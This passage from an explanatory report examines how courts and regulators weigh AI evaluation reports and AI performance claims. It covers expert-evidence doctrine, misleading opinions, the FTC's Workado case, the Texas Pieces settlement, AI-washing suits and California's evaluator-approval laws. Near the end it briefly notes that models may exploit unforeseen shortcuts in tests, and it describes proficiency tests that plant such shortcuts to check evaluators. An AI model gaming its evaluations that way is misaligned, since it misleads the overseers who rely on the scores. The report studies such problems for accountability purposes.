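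A judgement that a model's risk is low would do much worse, since it has no error rate. But *Daubert* concerned scientists, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Supreme Court considered an expert who worked largely from experience. He had examined a burst tyre by eye and by hand, failed to find enough of the usual signs of misuse, and concluded that the tyre must have been defective. He could not tell from the tread whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, using whichever of the *Daubert* factors fit, and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It objected to his drawing that conclusion about that tyre from the inspection, though inspecting tyres by hand may be sensible in general.

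Under the notes to Rule 702, an expert who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how it applies to the facts. METR gave this kind of explanation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it wrote that nothing critical to risk had changed in the model's design or training incentives. An opponent could dispute that claim, but a bare statement that the risk is low would give an opponent nothing to examine and a judge little reason to admit it.

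### The analytical gap

An expert's conclusion can be unsupported even when the data are sound and the method is respectable. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer and blamed it on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the electrical transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after large doses of PCBs. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court noted that researchers had injected highly concentrated PCBs directly into the mice, whereas Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure, and that the mice had developed a different type of cancer from his. The studies of exposed workers did not adequately support the experts' conclusion either. In one, the researchers found an excess of lung cancer deaths but declined to conclude that PCBs had caused it.

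In *Joiner*, the Court's main holding was that appeals courts must defer to trial judges' rulings on whether to admit expert testimony. Its explanation of why the trial judge could exclude the experts has had more influence. A court need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The Court had told judges in *Daubert* to look at methods and not at conclusions, but it now added that the two are not entirely distinct.

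The invented group's boldest claim has this kind of gap. It covers most routine faults in business software, but the group's tasks came from accounting and stock-control programs. A judge could exclude the claim without finding it false, because nothing in the report connects it to those tasks.

Justice Stevens disagreed with part of the decision. Joiner's experts had not claimed that any single study proved their case. They had weighed all the evidence together, and Stevens pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks in the same way. He saw nothing unscientific in experienced professionals doing so. A court that requires each study to support the conclusion alone will reject some conclusions that the studies support together. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, which rests on several benchmark scores and a long-term trend, could fail if a court assessed each piece of evidence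 separately. But an expert with no argument could also claim to have weighed all the evidence. The majority offered no measure of how wide a gap between evidence and conclusion is too wide, so two judges can disagree about the same evidence.

### Reports offered without their authors

An evaluation report raises another difficulty in court, because its writers may not be there to answer questions. A written statement offered to prove its contents is hearsay, and judges exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Rule 803(8) makes an exception for the records of public offices. In civil cases it covers "factual findings" from a legally authorised investigation, and for years American courts disagreed about whether that phrase excluded opinions. When Congress considered the rule, a House committee wrote that it did, a Senate committee disagreed, and nobody reconciled the two views.

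The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training aircraft crashed in 1982, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the plane's manufacturer and the company that serviced it, arguing that the engine had lost power. The companies blamed the pilots and relied on a report by a Navy investigator, William Morgan, who had sorted his statements under "finding of fact", "opinions" and "recommendations". Under "opinions" he wrote that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened, and that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep the proper interval from other aircraft.

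The Court held that the jury could hear such opinions if they came from a factual investigation and the report was trustworthy. It gave little weight to Morgan's headings. Under "finding of fact" he had written that the engine was running at reduced power when the plane hit the ground, but he had presumably inferred this from the wreckage, so it could equally be called an opinion. The Court said that any line between fact and opinion within such a report would be "inevitably arbitrary", and that judges should instead decide whether the report, or any part of it, is trustworthy. The drafters of the rule had suggested considering how promptly the investigation took place, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and whether the prospect of litigation might have biased the report. In an earlier case about another Navy crash, a trial judge had excluded the report because the investigator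 was inexperienced and the subject highly complex.

The trial in *Beech* also shows how selective quotation can mislead a jury. Morgan had added a caveat that loss of engine power remained possible. The jury heard his probable cause but not the caveat, and the record gives no reason for the omission. The companies' lawyers also questioned Rainey's husband, a Navy instructor, about two remarks in a letter he had written to Morgan that seemed to support the theory of pilot error. The trial judge stopped the husband's lawyer from presenting the letter's main argument, which was that the engine had failed. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have heard that argument, because when part of a document would mislead, the other side may present the rest. By the same principle, if one side quoted METR's figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other could add that METR considered none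 of its three figures robust.

*Beech* would help some evaluators more than others. CAISI is part of a public office, though a judge would have to decide whether tests that no law requires amount to a legally authorised investigation. METR is a private body, so its reports would need another route into evidence. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party. People suing a developer could therefore put its system card in evidence, but the developer could not rely on that rule to use the card in its own favour.

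English judges faced a similar question after a vintage Tiger Moth biplane crashed in 2011, killing a passenger, Orlando Rogers. His mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, for negligence and wanted to use as evidence the report of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the government body that investigates air crashes. In the Court of Appeal case *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), usually known as *Rogers v Hoyle*, Hoyle argued that an old rule keeps the findings of one tribunal out of a later trial, that the report did not comply with the procedural rules for expert witnesses, and that the judge should in any case have used his discretion to exclude it.

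All three failed. The old rule exists because trial judges must decide on the evidence before them, not adopt another decision-maker's conclusions. The Court of Appeal held that it does not exclude evidence from expert investigators. The procedural rules apply to experts whom the parties engage for a lawsuit, and nobody had engaged the AAIB. Sheehan (2014), who represented the Secretary of State for Transport in the appeal, describes AAIB reports as mixing statements of fact and opinion. According to Stewarts, the law firm that acted for the family, the first judge, Mr Justice Leggatt, accepted the opinions in principle where they came from qualified experts on matters needing special expertise.

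Hoyle had also complained that he could not test the report properly because it did not name its writers. HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) notes that this did not persuade Leggatt, and that the weight of the report was a question for the trial court. English judges can be relaxed about admitting such material because they usually decide civil cases without a jury, and can read a doubtful report and discount it. Readers of evaluation reports can do the same, so they don't need to exclude anything.

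The AAIB has advantages that explain some of the trust placed in it. Its inspectors can enter the site, take the wreckage, summon witnesses and require answers. Their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Anyone whose reputation a report is likely to damage has 28 days to respond before it is published. The public cannot see most of the underlying records, including witness statements and cockpit recordings, so it has to trust much of what the AAIB reports. Outside evaluators of AI often ask for similar trust, but they usually need the developer's consent to see anything inside the company.

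### Laboratory analysts in criminal trials

In the United States, the Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied this right to laboratory reports. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had proved that a substance was cocaine by submitting sworn certificates from the analysts who tested it. The Court held by five votes to four that the certificates were testimony, so the defendant was entitled to question the analysts.

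Massachusetts had argued that neutral scientific testing left little to question. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that the certificates gave only the result, so the defendant did not know which tests the analysts had run, whether the tests were routine, or whether interpreting them took judgement or skill the analysts might have lacked. The dissenters thought the Amendment was not meant to cover witnesses like analysts, and that calling them to court would be a heavy burden for little benefit.

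Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, the Court considered a report of a driver's blood alcohol. The state's highest court had held that the analyst merely copied down a machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact, that it was the right sample, and that he had followed the procedure. A score in an evaluation report depends on similar assurances. The 342 passes, for example, mean little unless the group tested the system it described.

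In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so another scientist read her notes and report and gave what prosecutors called his own independent opinion. The state courts had reasoned that her statements were before the jury only to explain his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that when an absent analyst's statements support the expert's opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them as true. It left the state courts to decide whether her statements counted as testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that lower courts have since split over whether an expert may rely on such a report without revealing it to the jury. Most seem to think not, which is in tension with Rule 703, but the Committee has put off any amendment because it expects the Supreme Court to return to the question.

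*Melendez-Diaz*, *Bullcoming* and *Smith* apply only to evidence offered against the defendant in a criminal case. Rules 701, 702, 703 and 705 and the *Daubert* factors apply in both civil and criminal trials. In both, Rule 704 lets experts give an opinion on the issue the jury must decide, but in a criminal case they may not say whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. Prosecutors cannot use Rule 803(8) to put an investigation's findings before the jury, but defendants can.

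The Sixth Amendment will rarely apply to evaluation reports, since evaluators seldom write them to help convict anybody. But the logic of *Smith* also applies outside criminal law. The benchmark scores behind METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol came from OpenAI, and they support the verdict only if they are right. A reader who cites METR as independent confirmation is therefore partly relying on OpenAI. In a civil case, Rule 703 would let METR's witness rely on OpenAI's scores if other experts would reasonably do so, and the opponent could ask the witness what checks METR had made.

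### Opinions that mislead

Calling a claim an opinion can also change who is liable when it turns out to be wrong. The leading American case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. A registration statement is the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaves out a material fact whose absence makes the statement misleading. Investors need not show that the company meant to deceive them.

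The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact. In the Court's example, a company says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution available because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If competitors have the technology, the company has made an untrue statement of fact, even though it said "we believe."

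The Court then turned to omissions, which matter more for evaluation reports. Investors expect a company's opinion to fit the information it has and to follow some inquiry. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it has never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers advised the opposite, or if it knows that the government disagrees. But a company need not disclose every doubt. If one junior lawyer had reservations and six senior colleagues approved, leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not normally make the opinion misleading. Anyone who sues must identify particular facts about the inquiry that the company left out.

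Suppose a developer writes in a registration statement that it believes the risk from its models is low. Under *Omnicare*, that statement could mislead if it omitted that the developer had never tested the models with their safeguards off, or that an outside review it commissioned had reached the opposite conclusion. Omitting one engineer's dissent would probably not make it misleading. Section 11 covers only registration statements, so it does not apply to a system card that is not part of one. The reasoning is still useful to readers of any risk report, because a developer can report a sincere opinion and accurate numbers and still mislead by leaving out how little it did to assess the risk.

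A credit rating such as AAA expresses a judgement about whether a borrower will repay. For decades, rating agencies argued that their ratings were opinions on matters of public concern, with the same constitutional protection as a newspaper editorial, and American courts often agreed. The argument weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, when highly rated securities failed. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a suit over ratings that the agencies had provided to a select group of investors rather than to the public. The judge also rejected the defence that ratings are mere opinions, since the investors alleged that the agencies had no reasonable basis for theirs.

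In 2010 Congress also removed an exemption that had let companies quote credit ratings in a registration statement without the rating agencies' consent as experts. Consenting would have exposed the agencies to liability under section 11, and they refused, presumably because they were less confident in their defence without the exemption than they had claimed in court.

An Australian court went further in 2012. Bathurst Regional Council and other local councils had sued after losing most of the money they put into complex notes that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA. Justice Jagot held that the rating conveyed both that the agency believed the notes had an extremely strong capacity to pay and that it had formed this opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. She found that neither was true. Among other failings, the agency had accepted a much too low figure for market volatility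 from the bank that designed the notes. An appeal court upheld the finding against the agency in 2014. The reasoning applies well to a published verdict on an AI system, such as "low risk". Readers who cannot check the verdict take it as a sign that somebody competent did the work, and whether that happened is a question of fact.

### Evidence that a machine produced

Rule 702 applies to a person who testifies as an expert. If an expert witness uses an AI system, the judge examines the system as part of the expert's method. But a party might offer the system's output without an expert, through a witness who, in the Advisory Committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button". *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

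The proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the version published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales, were exempt. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

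The Committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Association for Justice worried about its effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others disagreed over whether a party should always need an expert to vouch for an AI system, or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

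On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence", as defined by statute, and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The Committee asked to hear from specialists before sending the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the specialists' session on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching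 toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

The redraft's explanatory note is a good list of what to check in an AI system's output, even if the rule never takes effect. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output. They would also consider whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those organisations and the opposing party can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the party offering that result would usually fail, unless an expert could describe the training and show a low error rate, for example through validation studies. An evaluation report would then be evidence of how reliable the system's output is.

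Rule 707 concerns what an AI system produces, and an evaluation report concerns the system itself, but the two overlap when a model scores the test. A second model graded the agent's explanations, so some of the invented group's 342 passes are an AI system's verdicts. The hidden checks on the other programs are closer to the thermometer, because although they can be wrong, anyone can read them and see what they test. The grading model's verdicts look the same in the table, and the report's readers would need to know how often engineers who graded the same explanations agreed with them. If the group never made that comparison, its total depends partly on judgements that nobody has yet had the chance to question, like the judgement behind the analysts' certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* that a substance was cocaine.

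## AI performance claims challenged in legal proceedings

Few courts have ruled on whether a published performance figure for an AI system was accurate. Companies tend to settle such disputes, and judges dismiss many investor lawsuits before anyone has examined the tests. Press coverage often blurs the legal distinction between allegations, settlements and findings. An allegation is one side's account. A settlement records what the parties agreed to do, often alongside a denial of wrongdoing. A finding is a decision about what happened, made by a court or another body that has weighed the evidence.

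### A detector advertised as 98 per cent accurate

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sells a tool that labels text as human-written or AI-generated. It advertised the tool as more than 98 per cent accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The news site CyberScoop reports that Workado also offered a version of its software that would "transform AI text into undetectable AI content".

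In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading customers about its AI-text detector. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the model behind the detector was about 53 per cent accurate on non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to work only on academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the complaint as saying that the training texts were abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado's website had promised training on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. The FTC also alleged that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and had never tested its accuracy on the kind of text customers typically submitted.

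The 98 per cent figure may well have come from a test on abstracts. If the allegations are right, the mistake was to apply it to every type of text, much as the hypothetical group applied its results on accounting programs to business software in general.

The FTC charged that Workado's claim of 98 per cent accuracy was false or misleading, or else that Workado lacked substantiation when it made the claim, so the FTC did not have to prove that the figure was wrong. The substantiation rule requires an advertiser to have adequate evidence for an objective claim before making it. The reasoning is that a buyer who reads "98 per cent accurate" assumes that somebody has measured it, so the advertisement implies that the evidence exists. If the advertiser mentions evidence, with words such as "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence.

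A company must have adequate evidence for a performance claim before advertising it. Good results obtained afterward do not cure the violation, and a company that guesses a figure breaks the rule even if the figure is right. To prove the claim false, the FTC would have to show how accurate the detector is, but to prove it unsubstantiated, the FTC only has to show that the company's evidence was too weak.

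Workado settled with the FTC under a consent order that allows it to make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and Workado has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and, within a day of making a claim, post a description of it on any of its web pages about the product. In effect, Workado must publish a short evaluation report with every claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. The Commission gave it final approval on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

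No court ruled on the allegations, so nobody cross-examined the people who produced the 53 per cent figure either. The FTC's analysis gives that figure as the accuracy on AI-generated text, but the agency's April announcement gives it as the accuracy on general-purpose content as a whole. Truth in Advertising described the result as "a hair better than a coin toss", which is true only if the figure covers all general-purpose content.

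Suppose a customer submits 1,000 marketing texts, half of them written by AI, and the detector catches 265 of those 500. If it wrongly flags only 10 of the human texts, it classifies 755 texts correctly, and nearly all its warnings are right. If it wrongly flags 250, it classifies 515 correctly, and only about half its warnings are right, little better than chance. Both results are far below 98 per cent, so the ambiguity does not help Workado. But a buyer would need to know which reading is correct to decide whether to trust the detector's warnings.

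### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, which is the same figure. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces had developed the metrics itself.

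In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state considered the company's stated hallucination rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that advertising it may have violated the Texas law on deceptive trade practices. The attorney general's office announced that its investigation "found" deceptive claims, but no court tested its conclusion. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately.

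The agreement imposes no fine, although National Law Review notes that the Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. For five years, Pieces must explain in its advertising what its metrics mean, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces may ask the attorney general to end the agreement after one year.

The demand for definitions made sense because the advertised rate depends on which errors count as severe. Someone has to decide whether a wrong admission date, an invented allergy or a missed allergy is severe. Moving a type of error from "severe" to "moderate" lowers the rate without changing the software. An auditor who accepted the company's definition could confirm the figure without examining that clinical judgement.

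The rate would also be very hard to measure. If the true rate is p per summary, the chance of finding no severe error in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

n ≈ 3 / p

so a company that wants 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000 has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error in any of them. The material existed, since Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. But at five minutes each, checking 300,000 against patients' records would take one clinician working full time about twelve years. A company could use software to do the checking, but the rate would then be only as good as that software's ability to notice errors.

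To test whether a performance claim is substantiated, a regulator who knows nothing about clinical language models can still ask how many summaries were checked, who checked them and what they counted.

### What investors have to show

Investors have brought more of these disputes to court than regulators have. They accuse companies of "AI washing", which means overstating what their AI can do or how much they use it. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) counts seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025.

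These investors carry a much heavier burden than the FTC did against Workado. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires people who allege fraud to identify each misleading statement and set out facts that point strongly to recklessness or an intent to deceive. Investors also have to explain why the statement was false when the company made it, and showing that the company had inadequate evidence for it is not enough. They usually have to do all this before they can demand the company's internal documents, and often without having seen any test records.

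Most lawsuits over AI performance claims fail, at least in part. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, examined the nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and found that judges had granted every motion in whole or in part. A suit that loses only some of its claims can proceed with the rest, and the firm concluded that AI cases were about as likely to survive as any others. In April 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed an investor's suit over a data engineering company's statements about its AI. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026) that the investor had not adequately pleaded that the statements were false, that the company intended to deceive, or that the statements caused the loss.

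Judges often say that a statement was puffery, meaning that it was too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors challenged Tesla's statements about its self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the court treated descriptions such as "superhuman", and the ambition to get "as close to perfection as possible", as corporate optimism. It treated projected launch dates as forecasts, which the 1995 Act protects.

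Together with Workado and Pieces, the Tesla ruling suggests that a percentage counts as a statement of fact and praise does not. Other cases fit this distinction less well. In *Dolly v. GitLab* (2025), investors challenged the software company GitLab over statements that included "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers", a specific claim that could be checked. According to Keystone, a consultancy, the court dismissed the complaint because the challenged statements were forecasts or puffery and the investors had not shown falsity or intent. The investors' underlying objection was that GitLab had exaggerated its AI and the demand for it, and a correct count of features would not show whether it had.

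A court let investors proceed with a claim against the health data company Sema4, which had described a "proprietary health intelligence platform" that used "state-of-the-art AI". The description gave no figures, and "state-of-the-art" is a stock advertising phrase. But the investors alleged that the platform did not exist or lacked what the company had described, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*. A company can exaggerate a product's quality fairly freely, but saying that it has the product is a statement of fact.

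Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, find that in early 2026 courts let suits proceed only over specific, verifiable statements about present conditions, and only where investors could point to internal facts from the same period that contradicted those statements. Bongiorno and colleagues work for WilmerHale, a corporate law firm, while Labaton represents investors, so each side has reason to choose examples that favor its clients. Their agreement on where courts draw the line makes the finding more believable.

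A number is a good sign that a statement is one of fact, but the better test is whether records that existed at the time could have contradicted it. "Superhuman" fails that test in a speech about cars, but it is a claim readers can check when it appears in an evaluation report beside a table comparing a model's scores with those of human professionals. Defence lawyers writing in Law360 similarly warn companies that the puffery defence will not protect aspirational language paired with hard metrics, or a statement made shortly before or after data suggesting otherwise.

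This gives companies a reason to be vague. Workado gave a figure for its detector and faced 20 years of supervision, but it might have faced no action if it had called the detector "super" instead. Substantiation requirements cannot correct this because they apply only to claims definite enough to need evidence. A reader of a system card could reasonably treat a strong adjective without numbers as a warning, even though a court would treat it as harmless.

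The clearest finding comes from Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the state's business court, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case, meaning she decided part of it without a trial because the evidence left no real dispute about the important facts. Bloomberg Law interprets the ruling to mean that a company that falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment can be liable for fraud and cannot excuse the claim as puffery.

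The ruling appears to be McCormick's letter of 24 April in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al* (2026), which dealt with eight pending motions, including two requests by the plaintiff for sanctions. She addressed it to the plaintiff's lawyer and directly to the defendants, so the defendants were probably representing themselves. If so, their side may not have been argued strongly, and a better-defended company might make more of the distinction between a product that does not work and one that works badly. Most disputes about evaluation reports will be about products that work badly or only some of the time.

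### An expert who asked a language model

In the cases so far, the challengers attacked a company's claim about its own product. In a San Francisco copyright suit, where authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML over the use of their books, the AI companies are instead attacking someone else's test of a model. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a large collection of books.

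In one lawsuit, authors want to show that a language model memorised their work. *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the defendants' objection that one of the authors' witnesses does not become an expert by asking ChatGPT whether a model memorised the works and "parroting" its answers. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026), apparently about the same case, reports the authors' reply that their witness is an expert in how people train and use language models, and that using one as a judge is no reason to exclude his opinion that the model memorises authors' works and styles.

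Both sides have a point. Experts routinely rely on instruments, and a chemist isn't expected to detect cocaine by eye. But a chemist can explain how the instrument works and how often it errs. Unless the plaintiffs' expert checked ChatGPT's judgments against human ones, the defendants would be right that the opinion is ChatGPT's, which no lawyer can cross-examine.

The two halves of his opinion also need different proof. A program can find the longest run of words that a model's output shares with a book, and anyone can repeat the search, so whether the model memorised text can be largely a matter of fact. Style has no comparable measure, so whether a paragraph imitates a particular novelist is a judgement, even when a machine makes it 10,000 times and the expert reports the total as a percentage. A judge could sensibly admit his opinion on memorisation and exclude his opinion on style.

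Earlier rulings on experts who used AI give only limited guidance. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, a federal judge excluded the declaration of Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, because it cited articles that an AI tool had made up. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the judge objected to experts letting AI's answers replace their own judgement, not to Hancock's use of AI in research. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had used a language model to double-check his work. That expert's opinion would have stood without the model, whereas the opinion of the authors' witness in San Francisco would not, if the defendants there are right.

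Judge Charles Breyer has not yet ruled on the motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. The court has moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, when he will also consider whether to decide parts of the case without a trial. He will apply Rule 702 and *Daubert* to a method that evaluators use every day. Besides objecting to the method, the defendants deny that skill in questioning a language model is expertise at all. The plaintiffs answer that knowing how such models work is the expertise the question calls for.

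## Who is qualified to evaluate

The judge in the Databricks case has to decide whether a witness knows enough to give a particular opinion, while several American states are trying to decide in advance which organisations may evaluate AI systems.

Anyone deciding who is qualified to evaluate an AI system has to judge both competence and independence. Competence is the ability to produce a sound result, and an evaluator can have either without the other. A developer's own testers may know better than anyone how to get the best performance from a model, yet have reason to hope for a particular score. A university group with no ties to the developer may use a poor harness and, in good faith, report too low a score. Removing conflicts of interest would make the developer's testers more credible but would not help the university group.

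### What an evaluator needs to know

Suppose the invented group, after its work on software repairs, agrees to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its engineers could run the model and count the results, but they would need a biologist to tell a useful answer from a merely fluent one. The domain knowledge an evaluation needs can also be ordinary. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes an automotive client that worried an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her team had to devise a test. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, and most of the people it quotes sell evaluation services.

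An evaluator who does too little to elicit a model's abilities misses some of them, but one who tunes the prompts too closely to the test tasks gets a score that the model will not repeat elsewhere. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to record every change they make to the prompts or scoring, and its effect on the results. The evaluator also needs to know enough statistics to work out how many tasks a comparison requires, and to notice when a benchmark has become so easy that all the strong models score near the top.

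Security matters because an evaluator may hold an unreleased model, or answers that would help an attacker. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for an outside body to check the physical and computer security of evaluators and their staff.

Few people have all these skills. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers and the evaluators those companies hire. The best place to learn how to draw out a new model's abilities is often the company that made it. A strict rule against past ties to developers would therefore exclude many of the most competent people, but a lax one would leave the work to people who share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter.

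### Why a track record is hard to build

Goldman's test of past success works poorly for evaluators of AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average. By the time anyone could check an evaluator's verdict against experience, most users may have moved on to another model. Success with an old model is also weak evidence of skill with a new one, which may need a different harness or find shortcuts nobody has seen. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that evaluators' online profiles can sound amazing, "but have they ever really done any of this?"

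Forensic laboratories face a similar problem and use proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct answers the organisers know. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators, with some test cases hidden among their ordinary work so that they don't know when someone is checking them.

An organiser could, for example, test a candidate by planting 20 shortcuts in a set of transcripts. A candidate who found 19 would score 95 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. A useful test would need many more planted cases, and it would still contain only the kinds of shortcut that the organiser had thought of.

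Certificates go out of date too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a certificate that evaluators would renew periodically, and give the example of a certificate that privacy professionals must renew every two years. At the current pace, a laboratory would release about a dozen models in that time.

### From application to withdrawal

Many of the new laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a public authority approves to assess whether AI systems meet stated criteria for safety or risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe how approval should work over an IVO's life, though most of the institutions in their proposal do not exist yet. Some of them run the kind of organisation that would get work under the proposal.

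An applicant would first show its technical and domain expertise and its quality-control procedures. The authority would then approve it for particular kinds of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI tutors in schools could not assess hacking ability. A group without all the necessary skills could apply as part of a consortium, with one lead organisation accountable for the result.

After approving an IVO, the authority would re-examine some of its evaluations, choosing some at random, some because much depended on them, and others after credible complaints. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, reviews audits in a similar way. The authority would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more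 tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the authority would bar the IVO from taking new work and could withdraw its approval. The authority would not run evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its competitors.

### What the laws require

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, puts part of this scheme into law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for removing approved ones. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risk and has enough technical experts, and, separately, whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also have procedures for considering whether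 to withdraw an IVO's approval over poor documentation, misrepresentation, security lapses, or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Under AB 1405, signed the same day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the same agency, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must pay a fee, supply information about themselves and follow rules on independence, and the agency can remove those who break the rules. The digest does not mention any examination of skill, so registration may identify an auditor without showing competence. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the controls, processes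 or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to registration, a firm that only measures what models can do may not have to register.

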